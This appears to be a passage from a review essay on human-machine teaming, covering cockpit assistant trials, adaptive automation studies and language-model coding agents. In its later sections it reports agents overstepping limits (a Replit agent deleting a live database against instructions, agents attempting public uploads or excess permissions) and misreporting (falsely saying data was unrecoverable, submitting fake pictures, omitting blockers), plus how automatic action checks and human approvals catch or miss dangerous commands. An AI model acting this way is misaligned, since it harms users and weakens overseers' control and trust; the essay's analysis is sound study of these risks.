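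The associate's developers also ran the trial and discussed the interventions with the pilots, who may have been reluctant to criticise it in front of them. That reluctance would affect the pilots' opinions more than facts such as whether the landing gear was down.

Finally, 45 ratings from so few people contain less information than they appear to. If the ratings were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 78% for clarity would run from about 64% to 87%. But one pilot's ratings tend to resemble each other. With *n* ratings, an average of *m* per pilot and a correlation *r* between ratings by the same pilot, the equivalent number of independent ratings is roughly

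*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

If each of the seven pilots gave about 6.4 ratings and ratings from the same pilot had a correlation of 0.3, the 45 ratings would be equivalent to only 17 independent ones. The interval would then run from about 54% to 91%.

The researchers acknowledged most of these limits. They called the study exploratory and tested no hypotheses, because experienced pilots are scarce and need long training on such a system. They gave up experimental control to get realistic missions and expert participants. The trial shows that the two designs can work together in a demanding simulation and that pilots accept the combined system. Showing that the associate makes crews safer would still require a comparison.

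### The fighter trials

A pilot who directs drones from a single-seat fighter has no second crew member to take over the flying. The Munich group began testing this harder case with German Air Force pilots in *MUM-T testing in the jet simulator "Pilot-in-the-Loop"* (2019), a four-week campaign with two pilots each week. The campaign combined adaptive help for the pilot with drones whose autonomy the pilot could raise or lower.

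Schwerd and Schulte report that pilots given that kind of choice in a fighter simulator picked a high level of automation when time was short, and controlled details themselves when they wanted to improve an automatic plan. The pilots also had very high trust in the drones, which made delegation easier but is only desirable if the drones were reliable enough to justify it.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (Dudek, 2025), a Munich dissertation on guiding drones from a fighter cockpit. As the pilot assigns each task to the drones, a second agent checks it. If the agent finds a problem, it criticises the order and suggests an alternative. Its worker role is narrower than the helicopter associate's, because it comments on orders and does not look after the pilot's other work.

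#### Where delegation went wrong

Ten fighter pilots each flew a simulated mission with three drones. They had to destroy two missile launchers and then support troops on the ground. Afterwards, Dudek replayed the mission with each pilot, stopping to ask what the pilot had intended. Dudek counted 178 cases in which pilots used a function correctly, 39 in which they used one wrongly, 22 in which they failed to use a suitable one, and 2 in which they used one for an unintended purpose.

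These counts do not give an error rate, because Dudek merged repeated correct uses of the same function to keep the interviews short. The causes of the 39 errors are more informative:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The pilot accepted an unsuitable default setting | 16 |
| The planner gave the task to the wrong aircraft | 9 |
| The pilot pressed the wrong button or made a similar slip | 7 |
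| The pilot misunderstood what a function was for | 5 |
| The pilot changed the plan but activated it much too late | 2 |

All 16 errors in the first row had the same cause. The drones followed their orders and flew at the standard altitude for reconnaissance, which was above the bottom of the clouds, so they could not take usable pictures. Some pilots noticed the mistake early, but for others it delayed the search. A critic that compared the altitude with the weather could have caught all of these errors, so a modest agent in the worker role could address the most frequent fault seen here in the tool role.

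In five of the nine errors in the second row, the planner assigned a task to the pilot's own aircraft when the pilot had meant to delegate it.

An important reason for the 22 omissions was that the pilot did not think of the function at that moment. Dudek leaves open whether more training would solve this, since high workload may have contributed.

#### Criticising a plan or proposing one

In a separate study with eight fighter pilots, Dudek compared two ways of helping pilots make decisions. One let the pilot decide first and then criticised the decision, while the other proposed a solution. The results suggest that criticism can make pilots better at detecting the system's errors but takes longer than a proposal.

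A likely explanation is that pilots who have already made a plan can compare the machine's answer with it, while those who receive a finished proposal have to construct an alternative before they can see what is wrong with the proposal. This fits the generation effect, which Onnasch and colleagues used to explain why people cope badly after a machine has been choosing for them. It also suggests that a system should criticise the pilot's plan when there is time and a mistake would be serious, and propose a plan when a late answer is worse than an imperfect one. Eight pilots are too few to establish when each approach is better, and Dudek recommends deciding case by case.

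Earlier studies, each with ten officers or officer cadets, showed that giving orders also competes with other work, so a designer who wants the pilot to make every decision has to allow time for it. Participants did worse on a second task when both tasks used the same form of input, such as speech, and did best on it when they could choose how to give orders. When the system started a dialogue, people answered more slowly by voice than by touch but made fewer errors. Dialogues that left them more choice took longer.

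*Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness* describes another fighter assistant, which adapts its help to what the pilot seems to be aware of. Pilots rated it positively in realistic missions, but it gave no useful help when they wanted to concentrate on a single task. Judging what a pilot wants is difficult because a pilot who ignores the rest of the cockpit on purpose can look much like one who has lost track of it.

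### Who should shift the work?

In a combined system, the pilot can delegate work to the machine associate, which researchers call adaptable automation, or the associate can take work from the pilot, which they call adaptive automation.

Designs that fall between the two are common. DLR tested two versions of a cockpit display with airline pilots. In one, tasks were reassigned only if the pilot agreed, and the pilot could choose between several solutions to a problem. In the other, tasks were reassigned automatically, and the pilot could only accept or reject a single solution.

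#### The evidence on average

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 experiments published between 2000 and 2025. Each compared automation whose level changed during the task with fixed automation or manual work. Positive numbers mean that the changing automation did better:

| Outcome | Average effect (Hedges' *g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
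| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider |

An effect of 0.35 is modest. If scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen person with changing automation would outperform a randomly chosen person without it about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The averages don't show whether the system or the user should shift the work, because Johnson included both kinds of study. They also combine comparisons with manual work and comparisons with fixed automation. An improvement over manual work may come from having any automation, so only an improvement over fixed automation shows that changing the level of automation helps.

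The numbers are also best treated as rough, because the paper does not list the 35 studies or report how much their results varied, although its method called for measuring this variation. The first three intervals have exactly the same width, which would be a surprising coincidence given that different sets of studies measured those outcomes.

In the meta-analysis, gains varied with what triggered the automation. Automation that responded to the operator's state brought the largest gains, followed by automation that responded to events. Automation that stepped in after poor performance brought the smallest and least consistent gains, though Johnson gives no separate figures. In experiments by Sauer and colleagues that the paper cites, people under high stress worked more actively and felt more confident when they controlled the level of automation themselves. Automation triggered by poor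 performance sometimes increased their workload, fatigue and anxiety. An operator who loses a task after every slip may well spend effort worrying about the next one.

Almost nothing is known about the effect on skills. Only two of the studies had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no significant difference from fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline.

#### The US Army handoff experiment

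*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, is a direct test of who decides. In the study, 24 Army aviators, with an average of about 2,600 flying hours, did four jobs at once on a desktop simulator: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks.

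The computer could take over any of the four jobs. It looked up the aviators' workload in a model with a score for each of 192 task combinations, rather than measuring it. When the score crossed an upper limit, the computer picked the job whose removal would help most. When the score fell below a lower limit, it picked a job to give back.

With voluntary handoffs, the computer only suggested the change by colouring a switch, and the aviator decided. With forced handoffs, it made the change itself, and the aviator could neither refuse nor ask for help. The researchers also varied whether a panel showed the estimated workload and the limits. Every aviator worked for ten minutes with each of the four combinations. These are the averages for the two kinds of handoff:

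| Measure | Forced | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Radio task score (out of 100) | 44 | 69 |
| Awareness: perceiving (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Awareness: understanding (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Awareness: anticipating (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 62 | 61 |

The first three differences were statistically significant. Aviators who made the decision themselves handled the radio much better and understood more, but they perceived slightly less of the current state. Having to decide did not noticeably raise their workload.

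The gain in understanding may be smaller than it looks, because one of the questions was which tasks had been automated in the previous round. People naturally remember switches they pressed themselves, and that knowledge is useful, but it isn't the same as understanding the flight.

Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handoffs produced better trust. Trust questionnaires showed no significant difference, so their conclusion rests mainly on eye tracking, which showed that aviators looked less at tasks the computer was doing. But looking less is also a sign of complacency. The computer performed at only about 80% on most tasks, so some checking was sensible, and the experiment does not show whether the aviators checked too little.

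The results for the panel are harder to interpret because the published averages contradict the paper's conclusion. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and made multitasking worse, and they recommend hiding it by default in demanding flight. But the average score for multitasking efficiency was about 0.80 with the panel and 0.63 without it. Monitoring was also slightly better with the panel, and anticipation rose from about 0.29 to 0.63. Only understanding was lower, at about 0.70 instead of 0.78. The NASA-TLX workload scores were nearly identical. Either the averages or the conclusion must contain an error, so the recommendation to hide the panel is unreliable until someone resolves the contradiction.

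The experiment therefore moderately supports letting people decide, but it compared asking with the strictest form of taking over. A system that takes over a task but lets the operator take it back immediately might do better than the forced version.

#### When there is no time to ask

Asking works only if the person notices the question and answers in time. Let *m* be the chance that they don't, and *L* the loss that follows. Let *w* be the chance that a takeover is unwanted, and *U* the harm it does in that case. Taking over without asking is better when

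*m* × *L* > *w* × *U*.

In an example with invented numbers, suppose that a busy crew misses 5% of questions and that 30% of takeovers are unwanted. If the helicopter is about to land with its wheels up, the loss from a missed question might be 10,000 and the harm from lowering the wheels needlessly 10. The expected losses are then 500 for asking and 3 for taking over, so the associate should lower the wheels. If the decision is whether to redirect a drone, the loss from a missed question might be 50 and the harm from an unwanted change 20. The expected losses are then 2.5 for asking and 6 for taking over, so the associate should ask.

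The same system can therefore need both kinds of handoff. The choice between them depends less on the agent's ability than on how much worse one mistake would be than the other. This supports the Munich rule that the associate may take over only when the risk is high. But the rule doesn't account for the harm from an unwanted takeover, which made the 737 MAX system so dangerous.

### NASA's airliner with one pilot

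NASA's concept for airliners with smaller crews combines the roles differently. In *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, Shively, Brandt and colleagues describe a domestic flight with one pilot on board. A dispatcher on the ground does some of the missing copilot's work while following many other flights. In an emergency such as an engine fire, or if the pilot is incapacitated, a ground pilot joins and can fly the aircraft remotely.

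The researchers used the Munich group's symbols to work out who would do what after a fuel leak:

| Step | Relationship |
|---|---|
| Automation detects a fuel imbalance and alerts the pilot and dispatcher | Communication only |
| The pilot asks an onboard agent for a diagnosis, then has it manage the fuel | Hierarchical |
| The pilot and dispatcher discuss landing elsewhere | Heterarchical |
| The dispatcher has a planning agent find an airport | Hierarchical |
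| The pilot and dispatcher agree on the new route | Heterarchical |
| The onboard agent arranges the change with air traffic control | Heterarchical |
| The pilot tells the agent to carry it out | Hierarchical |

Both humans delegate to agents, as the helicopter commander does, but the pilot works with another human, whereas the Munich design puts an associate in that role. A dispatcher can question the purpose of the flight, which the associate is not allowed to do. The associate watches one crew all the time, though, while the dispatcher has other aircraft to look after. A ground pilot who joins in the middle of an engine fire has not been following the flight and has to catch up during the emergency.

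*Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task* names two-way communication, transparency, and an operator-directed interface as three principles for the automation on the ground. The fuel example shows why transparency would matter on board too. Shively and colleagues give the fuel agent a level of automation at which it informs the pilot only if necessary. On Air Transat flight 236, automatic compensation helped hide a fuel leak. In NASA's example, the pilot already knows about the leak but would still need to see how fast the fuel is running out.

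In another of NASA's cases, the onboard agent goes from taking the pilot's orders to supervising the pilot. A pilot approaching Washington switches off the autopilot and turns toward the White House, less than 30 seconds away. The agent calculates the last moment at which the aircraft can still turn back, and warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, the agent locks the pilot out, corrects the course and alerts the dispatcher.

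The Munich rules do not allow for this reversal because they leave the final decision to the human worker. NASA included it because some pilots have deliberately crashed their aircraft, and with one pilot on board there is no colleague to intervene. Shively and colleagues found that the diagram of the system hardly changed even though the agent had gained far more authority, and concluded that such diagrams need to show authority explicitly.

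NASA worked through these cases only on paper, so they do not show how often an agent would lock out a pilot who was flying correctly. A faulty position reading could lead an agent to do this. The 737 MAX crews at least had switches that could cut off the motor. In NASA's concept, the dispatcher can give control back to the pilot, but would first have to understand what had happened on an aircraft seconds from restricted airspace, while following many other aircraft.

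## Do the trade-offs hold for language-model agents in office and software work?

Programmers and office workers already give considerable authority every day to agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These agents can write programs, analyse data or build presentations over many steps. Research on them is young, and much of it concerns programming. It suggests that the main trade-off in cockpits and control rooms also applies here, because people who hand over more of a job tend to finish more of it but understand less of the result.

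### Today's products in the two roles

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex is in the tool role when a programmer gives it a whole task, such as adding a payment page to a website. It may plan the work, edit many files and test the result without help. But it starts only when asked, and it may have no information about why the company wants the page.

An assistant that offers help unprompted during the work is close to the worker role. For example, it might be given the project's requirements, follow the programmer's changes and point out that a new page cannot handle refunds. Like the Munich helicopter associate, it checks whether the work serves its purpose.

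A chatbot that answers when asked fits neither role well. It is not a worker, because it takes no initiative, and it is hardly a tool when someone asks it how refunds usually work, because that person hasn't delegated any of the job. It becomes a tool when the person asks it to write the refund code and pastes in the answer.

People disagree about whether they want AI to be a tool or a worker. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees about the qualities they value in human co-workers and in AI. The employees disagreed over whether AI should take the initiative and whether it should own the outcomes of its work.

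### Where the cockpit comparison breaks down

Someone who receives a report or a program from an agent can often spend an hour checking it, ask a colleague, or undo the change later, whereas a pilot may have only seconds to check a machine's proposal. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) covers nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, although an AI model made that classification.

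Other differences make checking harder. A drone's route fits on a map, but a coding agent can produce thousands of lines of code in a few minutes. Faults may also take longer to appear. A bad route becomes obvious when the aircraft reaches a storm, while a program with a wrong tax rule may run for weeks before a customer complains. By then, other programs may depend on the faulty one.

The agent can also change without the user noticing. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that updates to the model, its instructions or its memory can make the same agent behave differently from one session to the next. What a user has learned about the agent's weak points can therefore be out of date by the next session. They also argue that a person can lose any real control over the work even when the person and the agent share an accurate understanding of it.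 Their argument is theoretical, and they offer no new data.

In office work, the nearest counterpart of situation awareness is understanding one's own work product:

| Situation awareness | In the cockpit | In office or software work |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Noticing the storm | Knowing what the program or report contains |
| Understanding | Realising that the aircraft cannot fly over it | Knowing how the product works and what it assumes |
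| Anticipating | Expecting the gap in the clouds to close | Foreseeing what will break if the data change |

A pilot needs this awareness during the flight, whereas an office worker can regain it later by studying the finished work, though the worker may never find the time. The loss is also easier to measure in office work, because a researcher can take the agent away and ask people to explain what they have just made.

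### Finishing the work or understanding it

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. Everyone had 30 minutes and the same coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company.

The task was easy to get wrong because the data did not record who had left, as the instructions explained, and participants had to invent a stand-in for that information. In the researchers' own trials, an agent given only the instructions built a circular model. Such a model might label people who attend few meetings as leavers, then use the number of meetings to "predict" who will leave. Its measured accuracy is 90% or more, but it provides no information about who actually leaves.

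The researchers scored each result for completeness and for validity, meaning whether the analysis made sense. They also tested whether participants could explain it, for example by naming the information that their model used. They then compared the people who understood their work well with those who did not:

| | High understanding (7 people) | Low understanding (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 30% | 76% |
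| Validity | 62% | 51% |

The difference in completeness was statistically significant (*p* = .015), but the difference in validity was not. The researchers also rated how much of the decision-making each person kept. People who kept more of it tended to understand more (a correlation of .73) and finish less (−.59). Two designers handed in complete work but scored zero on understanding.

#### Checks that did not work

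Fifteen participants got as far as a trained model. Eleven of those models were circular, and none of the 11 participants noticed. Two participants asked the agents to check the work and reached full completeness, but neither found the error. Reading everything the agent wrote did not reliably help either. One designer kept reading even though she said she could not spot problems.

People also missed errors when no AI was involved. In a separate exercise, participants reviewed a finished analysis that reported correlations of almost zero but discussed what a negative correlation would mean, and nobody pointed out the mismatch. An agent can therefore increase the amount of work that needs checking without being the reason people check it badly.

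People who were more comfortable delegating to agents were more confident in their results and more satisfied, but their work was no more complete or valid.

Expertise helped only when people applied it. Participants with more data-science experience averaged 51% on understanding, compared with 22% for the others, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them gave the job to three agents at once and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Novices may fail to understand results more often, because agents let people take on unfamiliar work, which they are least able to check. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and 36.9% described doing work with AI that had previously been beyond their reach.

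#### How far the result goes

The time limit probably exaggerates the trade-off. The company had given job applicants several days to do this task as a take-home test. With only 30 minutes, time spent on understanding left less time for finishing, but a careful worker might have done both in a week. Someone who has built very little also has less to explain. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies, which is reasonable for 20 people and one task.

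The pattern still resembles earlier findings on the degree of automation, in which people did better while the machine worked but often knew less about the situation. Nobody in this study had to continue working on the same model without the agent, so the study does not show how much the missing understanding would have hurt their performance.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

Understanding also matters for the next job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, a code library for running several processes at once. Half, chosen at random, could use a chatbot capable of writing the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

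The group with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives 67% for the group without AI in its summary, but the paper's difference of 4.15 points out of 27 implies about 65%. The gap is statistically significant (*p* = .010) and was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise an AI programmer. The group without AI had made more errors and had to fix them alone.

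People took about 23 minutes on average with AI and 25 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = .39). But four of the 26 people without AI reached the 35-minute limit before finishing the second task, while everyone with AI finished. Those four would have needed more time, so the true saving was probably larger.

The researchers watched screen recordings and found six ways of using the chatbot:

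| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
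| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts took about two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. But people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with.

In the last row, the two people did very well even though the AI wrote the code. The generation effect would predict a worse result because they had not written it themselves. Questioning the AI afterwards may replace some of the learning that comes from writing code, but a sample of two is too small to establish that.

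The trial used a chatbot, and people had to work out what to ask it. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents, which require less of this thinking. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Participants also took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show whether the difference lasts.

### Approving one action at a time

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. This "consent" arrangement worked well in five-minute drone missions, but a programmer may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

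Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for a whole task. People can compare a plan with what they want in a single decision, which is harder to do with a series of commands that often mean little individually.

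A better test of attention comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Separate software that automatically reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

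People also added almost nothing to the automatic check. They caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The result calls for caution because Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. The comparison also leaves out how often the check blocks harmless commands, so software that blocked everything would score 100%.

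In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But people did not choose between the two at random, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The agent goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison agrees that constantly asking the user does not produce safe behaviour. But he notes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) that the check let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without access to anything they could badly damage.

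#### From approving to interrupting

Users were already moving away from step-by-step approval before the default changed. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the time from when it starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

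Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The figures are consistent with that, but they do not measure whether people interrupt in time. Without approval requests, there may simply be more mistakes left to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop after ten.

The agent shares in this supervision by stopping to ask questions. On complex tasks, it did so more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. These questions make the agent more predictable but give the user some extra work, the same trade-off that drone operators face. Users probably think more carefully about which approach to take than about whether to approve the next command, much as they do when reviewing plans.

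### A deleted database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones.

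Lemkin's instructions should have protected the database, but the agent was still able to delete it. The remedy, a separate database, puts the live data out of the agent's reach, so the data is protected even if the agent ignores or misreads its instructions.

Anthropic describes three of its own incidents, all of which the automatic check stopped. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. In another, an agent tried to shut down about two thousand running processes and delete resources that hundreds of chips were using to train AI models. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a setting that would have given full control of the account.

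The upload resembles the Portland case, in which the order also left out something important. The upload was meant to share the report with colleagues, which a public website would also have done, but nobody had told the agent to keep the report private.

### Checking finished work

Even an agent that does no damage may deliver poor work. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its successor, Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

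That is rapid progress, but a client who accepted everything would still get unsatisfactory work more than half the time. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Delegating can save time at a success rate below one half, provided checking is quick enough. Let *T* be the time a person needs to do the job, *s* the agent's success rate, and *c* the time to instruct the agent and check the result. If the person has to redo every failed job from the beginning, delegating takes *c* + (1 − *s*) × *T* on average. This is less than *T* when

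*c* < *s* × *T*.

The median project in the index takes a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results. For a project of that length, the most time a person can spend on instructions and checking without losing by it is:

| Success rate | Time available for instructions and checking |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 17 minutes |
| 15.8% | 1 hour 49 minutes |
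| 41.3% | 4 hours 45 minutes |

Delegating such a project has gone from almost pointless to possibly worthwhile in about a year. The calculation optimistically assumes that the checker recognises every failure. If the checker catches 80% of bad results and accepts all good ones, 22% of accepted projects will be unsatisfactory at the latest success rate.

Some failures are hard to see. 新智元 describes a project in which GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model and submitted fake pictures of it. A reviewer could detect this only by opening the 3D model. AI reviewers are not yet a reliable substitute for people, since their estimates of two newer agents' success rates were about 2.5 to 3 times the actual rates.

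If the person who delegates work to an agent does not check the result, someone else may have to, so the agent can reduce one person's workload by adding to a colleague's. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of US desk workers had received "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but is of poor quality. The recipients estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it.

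#### Obstacles the agent does not mention

Checking takes longer if the agent's account of its work is incomplete. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions than the previous model in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

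Such an omission can turn a small problem into a serious one. If an agent reports that one of 12 monthly sales files was missing, the user can find the file in a minute. If it delivers an annual total based on 11 months without saying so, the user may not discover the error until someone compares the total with the accounts. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions, so designers can reduce them without waiting for a better model.

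#### How many agents can one person run?

The time needed for checking also limits how many agents one person can supervise. Claude Code's median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but Anthropic found that the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. According to the fan-out formula for drones, longer stretches of independent work should let one person run more agents.

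If an agent works alone for 40 minutes, needs 5 minutes of instructions, and produces work that takes 15 minutes to review, one person can run 40/20 + 1 = 3 such agents. If the person skips the review, the formula gives 40/5 + 1 = 9. A drone operator who tried to save time this way would soon have drones that were stuck or lost, but a programmer's nine agents would all appear to be making progress, so nothing would force the programmer to notice that they no longer know what the code does.

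### When the AI calls on the person

In all of these arrangements, a person organises the work. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had the AI organise it instead. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues had found that when AI is better than people at a task, the two together tend to do worse than the AI alone. One possible reason is that the person was directing the AI despite being worse at the task.

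In the experimental system, the AI divides the job into steps and asks the person for help when it needs something only they can provide, which may be a preference, a creative idea, private information, or permission. A questionnaire tells the AI beforehand what the person knows and which decisions they want to make themselves. The AI is in the worker role by the three questions used earlier, since it knows the objective, divides the work and starts the actions. The name "Human Tool" is misleading under the definitions used here, because the person also knows the objective and the result is supposed to suit them.

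Thirty-two people took part, 16 planning trips and 16 outlining stories. Each spent 15 minutes with the AI-led system and 15 minutes with an ordinary chatbot that had the same underlying model and left the person to lead:

| Measure | Person leads | AI leads | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning: accuracy | 73% | 87% | .003 |
| Story outline: score from an AI grader | 59 | 68 | .006 |
| Story outline: share of comparisons won, human raters | 37% | 61% | .003 |
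| Story outline: mental effort | 88 | 71 | .016 |

Mental effort also fell in trip planning, but not significantly (*p* = .08). Participants explained that they spent less time writing instructions and checking answers. They often described the system as a partner, which fits the evidence from the teammate debate that an agent's behaviour affects people's impressions more than its label does.

Unlike the chatbot, the AI-led system divided the task into steps, asked questions at particular moments, and followed guidelines on encouraging people and explaining itself. The experiment cannot show which of these differences helped, and a person-led system with the same guidance might have done as well. Tang and colleagues also report only their significant results, so the findings may look more consistent than they were.

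The tasks suited this arrangement because the participants were the best judges of what they wanted, and a mistake in planning an imaginary trip had no consequences. The same design would be riskier in the employee-data task, where the main error was in a technical choice that most participants did not understand. An AI that asked only about their preferences would not have raised that choice. Some people in the experiment already felt "carried along" by the system, and the researchers suggest adding checkpoints where users can take more control. They did not test whether participants could explain or repair the finished plans without the AI.
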